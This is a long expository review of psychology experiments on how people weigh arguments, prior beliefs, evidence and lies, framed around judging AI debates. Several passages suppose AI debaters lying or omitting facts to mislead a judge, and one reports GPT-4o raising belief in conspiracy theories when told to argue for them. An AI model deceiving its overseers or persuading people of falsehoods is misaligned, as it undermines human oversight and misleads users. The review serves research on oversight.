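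Hahn and Oaksford (2006) proposed using Bayes' rule to measure argument strength in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*. On this account, an argument is stronger when its evidence has a higher likelihood ratio.

They applied the idea to the argument from ignorance, which textbooks treat as a fallacy. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a weak argument. "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" also relies on a lack of evidence, but its strength depends on how hard people have looked for them.

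Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a drug has a harmful side effect. A small trial has a 10% chance of detecting the side effect if it exists and a 1% chance of reporting it by mistake if it doesn't. The trial is therefore slightly more likely to find nothing if the drug is safe (99%) than if it is harmful (90%). The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so if the trial finds nothing, the judge's confidence that the drug is safe should rise only from 50% to 52%.

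Now suppose that fifty independent trials have all found nothing. The chance of this is about 60% (0.99^50) if the drug is safe and about 0.5% (0.90^50) if it is harmful. The likelihood ratio is about 117, and the judge should be 99% confident that the drug is safe.

By contrast, a single trial that finds a side effect has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.01, or 10, and should make the judge 91% confident that the drug is harmful. Positive evidence is often stronger than negative evidence because many tests rarely give false positives but often give false negatives.

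The fifty trials are strong evidence only because they are independent. If each lasted a week and the side effect took a year to appear, fifty would be hardly better than one. A misleading debater could truthfully cite the number of trials but omit their length. The honest debater would then have to point out how short they were, and the judge would have to see why that matters.

### How closely people follow the standard

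Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had people read short dialogues and rate how convinced one of the characters should be. The ratings changed in the directions that Bayes' rule requires. Participants gave higher ratings when there had been fifty tests rather than one, when the evidence was positive rather than negative, and when the character already leaned towards the conclusion.

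The earlier experiment used only two topics, so Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, repeated it with 73 people and four new topics, including the privatisation of public transport. They varied the reliability of the source instead of the number of tests. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. The other two differences were in the predicted direction but tiny. Ratings averaged 4.53 for positive evidence and 4.27 for negative evidence, and 4.47 with stronger prior belief and 4.32 with weaker.

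Their second experiment tested whether people notice how complete a source of information is. If the organiser of a staff picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming, that is good evidence that he is coming when everybody has replied, but it means little when nobody has. The 72 participants drew similar distinctions between sources such as train timetables, library catalogues and newspaper archives. They didn't reject every argument with the same form as the one about ghosts. For the library catalogue, they found such an argument more convincing (6.2 out of 10) than the more ordinary kind of negative evidence (4.0).

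Other experiments compared people's ratings with exact predictions. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes one by Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) on the argument that something is bad because Hitler favoured it. Participants read versions of the argument about five topics, including transport policy and a smoking ban in parks, and rated how convincing each was. For each topic, they then estimated what proportion of the good policies and what proportion of the bad policies Hitler had been responsible for. Predictions calculated from these estimates using Bayes' rule accounted for 92% of the variation in average ratings between topics.

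This is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only five averages to predict. Participants also supplied the probabilities themselves, so the experiment tested whether their ratings agreed with their other beliefs, not whether those beliefs were accurate.

An experiment by Harris and Hahn (2009) avoided the second problem. Participants saw maps on which witnesses of limited reliability had marked where a body might be. The researchers could use the areas where the witnesses agreed and disagreed to calculate how likely the body was to be in a given place. These calculations accounted for 91% of the variation in participants' judgments, and a rival model in which people average the reports did much worse. However, all the information participants needed was on the map, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

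The Bayesian experiments show that people can combine evidence sensibly when they have reasonable estimates of how strong each piece is. Judges of AI debates may lack such estimates on technical questions. For example, a judge who doesn't know how often small trials miss side effects can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

Most of these experiments also asked how convinced someone else should be. What people think ought to be convincing may differ from what changes their own minds. A debate judge has to decide which answer is better supported, so the question about someone else may be closer to the judge's task.

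### When the source should count

Relying on a speaker's expertise can be part of thinking well, because under Bayes' rule a report from an unreliable source is weaker evidence. In the elaboration likelihood model, by contrast, it is mainly a shortcut.

Suppose a judge is 60% sure that a debater is correctly reporting a decisive test of a drug's safety. If the debater isn't, the report is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, whether or not the drug is safe. The probability of a favourable report is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, if the drug is safe, and 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, if it isn't. A judge who initially thought the drug was 50% likely to be safe should raise that to 80% after a favourable report. A more rigorous test wouldn't justify more confidence, because the remaining doubt is about the debater. The judge can go above 80% only by checking the report, for example against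 a passage quoted from the original document.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested how people combine an argument's source with its content. They showed 97 sixth-form students in South Wales dialogues in which a character claimed, for instance, that a drug was safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The character had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "excitingnews". The number of experiments made more difference when the source was reliable, as Bayes' rule predicts. Overall, though, the source had about one and a half times as large an effect as the amount of evidence, judging by the test statistics.

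This may have been reasonable, since fifty experiments reported in a junk email may not exist. But it suggests that when judges can't verify what debaters report, their verdicts will depend heavily on whom they trust.

### What sways readers without adding strength

Repeating a statement makes people more inclined to believe it, even though repetition adds no new support. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The Truth About the Truth*, combined 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. Most of the studies used trivia, which people have little reason to think about. Repetition seems to influence people less when they evaluate arguments. Mercier's review of citizens' discussions about policy found that better arguments generally changed more opinions, although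 repetition sometimes mattered more than quality.

Knowing a subject gives people little protection against the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes claims seem truer. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found the effect even for claims that contradicted something participants knew, such as that a sari is a pleated skirt worn by Scots. But when Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) asked people to judge whether statements were true on first reading them, in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, repetition had no effect on statements that participants knew enough to check. Telling debate judges to look out for errors may therefore help least with claims that only the debaters understand.

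Ease of reading has a smaller effect. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Participants judged slightly more of the statements true when the colours made the text easy to read. They had little other information to use, unlike a judge who has read two opposing cases.

The effect of the number of arguments is harder to interpret, since several good arguments should convince people more than one does. Chaiken (1980) found that involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whereas uninvolved readers responded to how likable the speaker was. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, varied both number and quality. Uninvolved students agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when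 the arguments were weak, while involved students responded to quality.

Adding weak arguments to a strong one can also make a case less persuasive. *The paradox of argument strength* describes experiments in which people read one strong argument, three weak ones, or all four. In one study the weak arguments added to the effect of the strong one, but in the next they diluted it. The researchers suspect that participants in the first study hadn't found the weak arguments much weaker than the strong one. Dilution looks like an error because even a weak argument gives some support, but readers might also suspect that someone who uses weak arguments has no more good ones.

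Sounding confident also helps speakers. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had people compare two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that shares would rise. People preferred the overconfident adviser to the more moderate one and thought he knew more. Trouche and colleagues found that a good argument can overcome this advantage on puzzles with a checkable answer, but people can't check a prediction about share prices in the same way.

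Irrelevant technical detail may be the greatest danger for a judge who knows less than the debaters. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good explanation or a bad one. The bad explanations mostly restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions in a way that had no bearing on the logic. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 81 participants with no training in neuroscience gave these average ratings:

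| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant neuroscience barely raised ratings of good explanations but cut the gap between good and bad ones by more than half. Participants still preferred the good explanations. Students taking an introductory neuroscience course were also susceptible. Experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant detail was included. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found the effect again in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, and adding pictures of brains didn't strengthen it.

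In a debate, the opponent could point out that the brain regions are irrelevant, which judges may see more easily when told than they would on their own. But if both debaters use technical detail, a judge may struggle to tell whose detail explains something.

### Whether people can learn to do better

In *Improving Students' Evaluation of Informal Arguments*, Larson, Britt and Kurby (2009) gave college and high-school students short arguments, each with one claim and one reason. Many students had trouble judging whether the reason supported the claim. A tutorial improved their evaluation of arguments overall, but they got better at judging support only if they received immediate feedback during training.

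Longer courses produce modest gains on average. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) combined 341 results from controlled studies that used standardised tests of critical thinking. Instruction raised scores by 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile of students who had not received it. Results varied widely between studies. Discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring all seemed to help.

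Argument mapping, in which students draw diagrams of how the reasons in a text support its conclusion, may do better. *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped arguments from philosophy papers and received weekly feedback. Their scores on logical-reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than those of a comparison group. The researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so the kind of student who signs up may explain some of the difference.

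These gains carried over to new subjects to some extent, since the admission test doesn't ask about philosophy. Mercier likewise reports that students who spend a lot of time arguing with one another get better at arguing about other topics, and later write essays that anticipate more objections and use better evidence. This shows that they produce better arguments, but not that they judge other people's more accurately.

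A course in reasoning also can't supply the specialist knowledge that protected Weisberg's experts. Training might still help judges follow an argument's structure, which Harrell doubted untrained people can do well. If immediate feedback matters as much as Larson and colleagues found, judges would need to practise on debates about questions with known answers, then apply what they learned to questions where nobody can tell them whether they were right.

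## Experiments on how prior beliefs affect the weighing of evidence

A judge who can follow an argument may still evaluate it by whether its conclusion sounds true. Irving and colleagues worried about this tendency, called belief bias. Psychologists have reported it since the 1920s, but many of the early experiments had weak controls.

### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran three better-controlled experiments with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One of them went like this:

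- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- So some cigarettes are not addictive.

The argument is valid, because if the first premise were true, the inexpensive cigarettes could not be addictive. But the conclusion is hard to believe. Changing the conclusion to "some addictive things are not cigarettes" makes it obviously true, but it no longer follows, because both premises could hold in a world where the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

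Most of the students found the premises inside a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article. The instructions told them to assume that the information was true and to say whether the conclusion had to follow. These are the percentages who said that it did:

| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
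| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

As measured by d', the students distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones better when they disbelieved the conclusion. Counting acceptance of a valid argument as a hit and acceptance of an invalid one as a false alarm, d' in the first experiment was 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones. In the other two experiments, it was 0.7 and 0.9 for believable conclusions, and 1.4 and 1.6 for unbelievable ones.

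Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. If so, an opponent in a debate could help by pointing out the gap in an argument the judge was about to accept. They also suggested that the students may have misunderstood logical necessity. The invalid conclusions did not contradict the premises, so students may have felt free to rely on their beliefs.

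The researchers also recorded students explaining their answers. In the second experiment, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises of a valid but unbelievable argument accepted it, compared with 5 of the 23 who did not mention both. The gap was smaller in the third experiment (22 of 33 against 12 of 31). Some students may have been justifying a decision they had already made, but the pattern gives an honest debater a reason to keep reminding the judge of the premises.

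It may be hard to screen out biased judges with a test. In the third experiment, each student saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted the first argument, nine accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, eight accepted the second. Some students apparently followed logic on one argument and belief on the other.

Outside the laboratory, it often makes sense to reject a valid argument for a plainly false conclusion, because at least one premise must also be false. Anyone who knows that cheap cigarettes are addictive should reject the first premise above. The students were told to ignore whether the premises were true, but a debate judge has to decide whether they are.

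### Mixed evidence on capital punishment

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied how people respond to evidence on a question they care about. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong views on capital punishment, half for it and half against.

Each student read about two invented studies. One found that capital punishment deters murder and the other found that it does not. For each study, students first saw only the result. They then read how the researchers had reached it, along with criticisms of the method. These are their average ratings of how convincing the studies were, on a scale from −8 to 8:

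| | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Lord and colleagues called this pattern biased assimilation. Supporters of capital punishment also said their attitudes had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said theirs had moved 1.7 points further against it.

In an appendix that reanalyses the experiment, Guess and Coppock (2020) point out that when the students knew only the results, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment reported moving in the direction of each study. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points against capital punishment after learning that one study had found no deterrent effect. But after reading about that study's method and its faults, they said the study had left them 0.7 points more in favour.

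This fits Mercier's suggestion that people may judge an unwelcome argument fairly but then turn to counterarguments. It is less encouraging for debate, where opponents criticise every piece of evidence, because a judge who leans towards one side could adopt the criticisms of unwelcome evidence and overlook the other criticisms.

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that participants spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

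### Prior belief against argument quality

In three experiments published in *Cognition*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann directly compared the effects of belief and argument quality on how people rate arguments (Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*). American participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated an argument about each. Good arguments gave statistics or explained causes, while bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. A separate group of 49 people had already judged the good arguments to be better when shown both kinds side by side.

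In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did. Asking people for their beliefs first might have encouraged them to use those beliefs in their ratings, so in the second experiment half of the participants rated the arguments first. The order made no apparent difference.

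In the conference paper *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 Americans rate 75-word arguments from 1 to 6. Some arguments cited an authority's view, such as President Biden's support for legal abortion. Others were inconsistent, with evidence against the conclusion placed between two pieces of evidence for it.

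Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Scores differed by 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 112 Americans. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones, and belief made a difference of 1.2 points.

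How much more belief matters than quality depends on the arguments tested. In the 2024 experiment, belief had about 2.5 times the effect of quality when the bad arguments were the inconsistent ones, but only about 1.3 times when they were the appeals to authority. Even worse arguments would have lowered the ratio further. The comparison also sets the most extreme difference in belief against whatever difference in quality the researchers happened to choose.

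The gap between ratings of good and bad arguments was about as wide for people who agreed with the conclusion as for people who did not. Belief moved all the ratings up or down, much as a response bias does. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023), an earlier analysis based on signal detection, found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. The two results differ, but neither suggests that strong opinions prevent people from recognizing an argument's quality.

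A shift of this kind can still decide a debate, because the judge is comparing arguments for opposite conclusions. Based on the 2024 averages, someone with the strongest possible opinion would rate an appeal to authority for their own side about half a point higher than a good argument for the other side. Someone whose opinion is one step from the middle of the scale would rate the good argument about 0.8 points higher. A judge with only a slight leaning should therefore be much easier to correct than one with a strong opinion.

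Hedrih describes a further check in the third experiment in *Cognition*, where the inconsistent arguments for the left-leaning and right-leaning positions on a topic used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with different conclusions. Participants on both the left and the right gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Britain, where 840 adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

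One explanation is that a congenial argument reminds readers of other things they know in its favour, which they then credit to the argument. The 2025 experiment tested this with a surprise memory test. If readers were doing this, they should have been more likely to "remember" congenial statements that had not been in the argument. They were, but only for inconsistent arguments, and the effect was about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. Memory therefore explains little of the difference in ratings.

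### Protecting a belief or making use of it

Psychologists offer two broader explanations. One is motivated reasoning, in which people evaluate evidence in a way that protects what they want to believe. The other is that people are doing roughly what Bayes' rule recommends. A surprising report is more likely to be mistaken than an expected one, so a reasonable reader should trust its source less.

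Suppose Nina thinks there is an 80% chance that capital punishment deters murder and Omar thinks there is a 20% chance. They both read a study that finds it does. Before seeing the result, they agree on three things:

- There is a 60% chance that the study is sound.
- A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time.
- An unsound study is no better than tossing a coin.

If capital punishment deters murder, the chance of this result is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. If it does not, the chance is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 26%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.8 for both readers. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

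| | Nina before | Nina after | Omar before | Omar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital punishment deters murder | 80% | 92% | 20% | 42% |
| The study is sound | 60% | 69% | 60% | 44% |

Nina now has a higher opinion of the study and Omar has a lower one, though neither has made a mistake or wished for a particular answer. Omar has also changed his mind about capital punishment more than Nina has. If a second, independent study of the same quality found no deterrence, both would return to their original beliefs.

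Both explanations therefore predict biased ratings. Polarisation does not rule out Bayesian reasoning either, although it looks harder to explain without a motive, since Nina and Omar end up no further apart after two conflicting studies. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, note that the same evidence can move two Bayesians further apart if they disagree about how likely it would be under each answer. This makes the Bayesian explanation difficult to refute unless researchers measure people's assumptions about those likelihoods in advance.

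The two explanations are hard to separate using political opinions, because people usually want their political beliefs to be true. A better experiment would vary what participants believe independently of what they want. Experimenters could tell half the participants that 80% of a factory's batteries last a year, and tell the rest that only 20% do. They could then promise half of each group a bonus if a particular battery lasts a year. Everyone would read the same report on that battery, from a tester whose past accuracy they knew, and rate how trustworthy the report was.

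If people only follow Bayes' rule, their ratings should depend on the factory's record, not the bonus. If they protect what they want to believe, those with a bonus at stake should trust good news more and bad news less. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that his next research step is to change people's beliefs directly, which would cover half of this design.

A judge with nothing at stake has less incentive for motivated reasoning, but would still discount surprising claims. Whether that discount helps depends on how accurate the judge's prior beliefs are. If most people share a misconception about a subject, their judgments will contain a systematic error even when they reason perfectly from what they believe.

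### Whether better reasoners are more biased

A well-known experiment suggested that more capable reasoners are more polarised. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2013) gave Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table described an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
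|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who did not use it. The cream seems to work because more people improved with it than without it. Readers have to compare proportions, instead of stopping at the largest number, to see that the people who used it did worse.

Other participants saw the same kind of table, but labeled as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream problem. On the gun problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than less numerate ones.

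Motivated reasoning could produce this result if people used their numerical skill only to avoid an unwelcome answer. The selective checking that Evans and colleagues proposed could also produce it, if everyone rechecked surprising results but only numerate people could find the mistake.

The result has not held up well. In a later test, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. So there is no good reason to avoid numerate people when choosing judges, although numeracy may not protect them from bias.

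### Whether evidence backfires

Some researchers went beyond the claim that people rate evidence with bias, arguing that contrary evidence can strengthen the belief it is meant to correct. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had people read mock news articles about the Iraq war. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. This became known as the backfire effect.

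In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2018) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably backfired by strengthening the belief it contradicted. If backfiring were common, an honest debater could harm their own case by presenting good evidence. In an interview with Poynter (2016) about an earlier version of the work, the researchers said that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least some way towards the facts, and did so more readily when the correction contradicted the other side.

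There are a few exceptions. In one experiment that Guess and Coppock mention, correcting a misperception about vaccines made reluctant people less willing to vaccinate, and the researchers later replicated the result. The correction changed what people intended to do, but they may have accepted it while thinking of other reasons not to vaccinate.

Guess and Coppock also tested whether evidence polarises people. They argue that Lord and colleagues could not have shown this in their 1979 experiment, because every student saw both studies and there was no comparison group to isolate the effect of the evidence. Lord and colleagues had also asked students how much their views had changed, instead of measuring the views before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views before and after has found polarisation on average. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence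 on Attitudes*, found that some individuals, but not many, became more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments of their own, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, in which chance determined what information each person saw. The minimum-wage experiment gives the clearest picture. The correction notice *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists these estimated effects on support for raising the wage, in scale points:

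| | Opponents of a rise | Moderates | Supporters of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in favour | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Information against | −0.13 | −0.66 | −0.48 |

All three groups moved in the direction of the information, a pattern called parallel updating. Only the effect of negative information on people who already opposed a rise could easily be due to chance. Supporters may have responded less to positive information partly because they had little room to become more supportive.

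The results of the capital-punishment experiment were more mixed. Among the 287 supporters, each contrary study lowered support by about 0.33 points. The other three effects, including both effects on opponents, were below 0.1 and could easily be due to chance. In the gun-control experiment, which surveyed 2,122 people shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, average attitudes barely changed. These results count against backfire, but they also show that people may hardly respond to evidence at all.

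Guess and Coppock could measure only group averages, so they could not rule out that some individuals shifted their views against the evidence. A few such people might have little effect on a large panel of judges, but a lone judge could be one of them.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence can persuade people who believe conspiracy theories, a group that might seem especially unlikely to respond to it. In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, then argued against the theory over three rounds of written conversation.

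Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The model could respond to each person's own reasons, which a printed correction cannot do. Mercier sees the same advantage in discussions between people. *Just the Facts* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, concluded that the model's facts and evidence accounted for most of the effect.

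The 2024 experiment tested only whether people would give up beliefs that were probably false, so people who shift their views towards whatever an AI tells them would also have looked reasonable.

In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. The model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and a later conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

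The conversations are closer to consultancy than to debate because only one side speaks. They make it less likely that prior beliefs will stop a judge from accepting a strong case, but more important that somebody challenges the false claims in a misleading case.

### From a harsh rating to a changed verdict

Guess and Coppock's work on capital punishment shows that people's ratings of evidence can be a poor guide to whether it persuades them. They repeated the original analysis on the 118 participants who saw one study on each side and found the same biased ratings. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 4.0 for how convincing it was, and the other study −0.1. But when Guess and Coppock compared the randomly assigned groups, they found that contrary studies lowered supporters' approval of capital punishment, while studies that agreed with their view had no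 detectable effect.

This is roughly what happened to Omar, who trusted the study less after seeing its result but shifted his view more than Nina did. People can call an argument weak because its conclusion surprises them and still become less sure of their own view. We therefore can't infer how much judges would change their views in a debate from experiments that collect only quality ratings, including those by Deans-Browne and colleagues.

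If capital punishment does deter murder, Omar is closer to the truth at 42% than he was at 20%, but he would still choose the wrong answer because he is below 50%. A second independent study of the same quality would take him to 67%. Someone who started at 5% would need three such studies to pass 50%.

A debate with a tight word limit might end before the honest debater has presented enough evidence to overcome a judge's prior belief. Asking judges for a probability as well as a verdict would at least show whether an honest debater was losing because the judge would not revise their estimate or because their initial estimate was too far from the correct answer.

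## Experiments on detecting lies

In the experiments on prior belief, participants had little reason to suspect that anyone was lying to them. The judge of an AI debate, however, may be reading lies in support of a false answer. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people can tell when a speaker is lying.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, speakers lie or tell the truth about something the experimenter can verify, such as their attitudes or an event they witnessed. Other participants then listen to each statement, or in some studies watch a silent video or read a transcript, and classify it as true or false. They don't know the speakers and have no time to check anything. Usually half of the statements are lies, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

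*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of studies from 206 documents, covering 24,483 listeners. In a typical study, 41 listeners each judged 16 statements, each just under a minute long. The meta-analysis excluded studies in which the listeners had training or a polygraph, or already knew the speaker.

On average, listeners classified 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies because they had a truth bias, calling about 56% of all statements honest.

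Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across studies, but the extreme results mostly came from studies with few judgments. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the standard deviation of the studies' true averages is only 4.5 percentage points. They think occasional reports of 70% accuracy are most likely due to luck.

Listeners have some ability to detect lies, since chance would almost never produce an average accuracy of 54% over so many judgments. Bond and DePaulo also express the same performance in a form that sounds much more impressive, as a standardised effect of about 0.40, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study.

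Listeners judged 61% of truths and 53% of lies to be honest, a gap of 8 points. The standardised effect is this gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much listeners' scores differ from one another. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect is 0.40.

Much of that variation is luck, because each listener hears few statements. If listeners guessed at random about eight truths, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. With 32 truths, it would be about 9 points, so the same 8-point gap could give an effect size about twice as large without anybody getting better at spotting lies. The percentage is more informative than the effect size for a judge who has to decide a single debate.

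### Words, voices and faces

Bond and DePaulo compared studies in which listeners could see the speaker, hear the speaker, or both:

| | Statements classified correctly | Statements called honest |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

People watching silent video distinguished lies from truths hardly better than chance. They also did worse with silent video than with sound in experiments that presented the same statements in several media.

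The results for transcripts matter most for AI debates. In ten comparisons, people who read a transcript were more accurate than people who watched a silent video, by 0.28 standard deviations. They were not reliably more or less accurate than people who heard the speaker, with or without video. Ten comparisons are too few to show that transcripts are just as good, but the results don't suggest that judges are much less accurate when they can't see or hear the debaters.

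Text may even remove a source of error. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed look less honest on video, whether or not they are lying. Bond and DePaulo found no such effect on how honest the speakers sounded. They suggest that people picture a liar as visibly tormented, and mistake an honest speaker's fear of being disbelieved for guilt.

### Choosing between a liar and a truth-teller

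The pooled rates also give a rough idea of how well listeners would choose between two speakers, as a debate judge must. The hit rate (lies called lies) is 0.47 and the false-alarm rate (truths called lies) is 0.39, so:

d' = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

Suppose a listener hears one liar and one truth-teller and picks whichever seems more dishonest, and that liars seem more dishonest by 0.20 standard deviations on average. If the two impressions are independent, equally variable and follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of either impression. The listener then picks the liar about 56% of the time, which is the share of a standard bell curve below 0.20/√2, or 0.14.

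This figure is calculated from pooled rates, and no experiment has confirmed it. Pooling people with different cut-offs can understate their ability. When Bond and DePaulo calculated d' separately for each group of listeners, it averaged 0.24, which would give about 57%. Only four of their 384 groups chose between a lie and a truth, and in those cases the same speaker told both.

In a debate, the two impressions would not be independent, since a good rebuttal makes one debater look better and the other worse. The 56% is best read as an estimate of the accuracy judges could achieve if they had only the debaters' manner and wording to judge by, and if AI debaters revealed their lies as much as people do.

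### Wrong cues or weak cues

One explanation for low accuracy is that people look for the wrong signs. In a survey of 58 countries, gaze aversion was the most commonly reported sign of lying in 51, although liars do not reliably avoid eye contact. Another is that lying produces too few signs for anyone to detect it well. Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people use imperfect cues to judge something they cannot observe directly.

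They began with the cues that listeners actually respond to, which may differ from those that people mention in surveys. These are some of the correlations they report, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| More plausible story | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| More logical structure | −0.16 | −0.34 |
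| Uncertain voice | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| More eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |

When judging whether someone is lying, people rely less on eye contact than surveys suggest. They rightly associate detail and plausibility with honesty, but treat these cues as much more informative than they are. Across 57 cues, the correlation between a cue and being judged a liar averaged 0.25 in absolute value, while the correlation between a cue and actually lying averaged only 0.09.

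The lens model then breaks listeners' accuracy, expressed as a correlation of 0.21, into three parts:

- Several cues together predict whether a speaker is lying, with a correlation of 0.36.
- Several cues together predict whether listeners will think the speaker is lying, with a correlation of 0.63.
- The two sets of predictions agree closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

Multiplying the three figures gives an accuracy of 0.21. If listeners weighted the cues perfectly, the last figure would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only to 0.23. If they also applied the cues with complete consistency, accuracy would reach 0.36, or roughly 65% correct judgments when lies and truths are equally common.

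Better cues would improve lie detection more than greater skill would. Hartwig and Bond cite a review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, in which the available cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80. If lies were that predictable, the judgments of listeners with their current skill would correlate with the truth at 0.47.

The 0.93 is less certain than the other figures because Hartwig and Bond inferred it from them rather than measuring it. They also assumed that the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. If the errors are related to the extent found in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86.

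More direct evidence also counts against the wrong-cue explanation. In 25 sets of speakers, the cues most strongly associated with lying tended to be those most strongly associated with being judged a liar (a correlation of 0.72).

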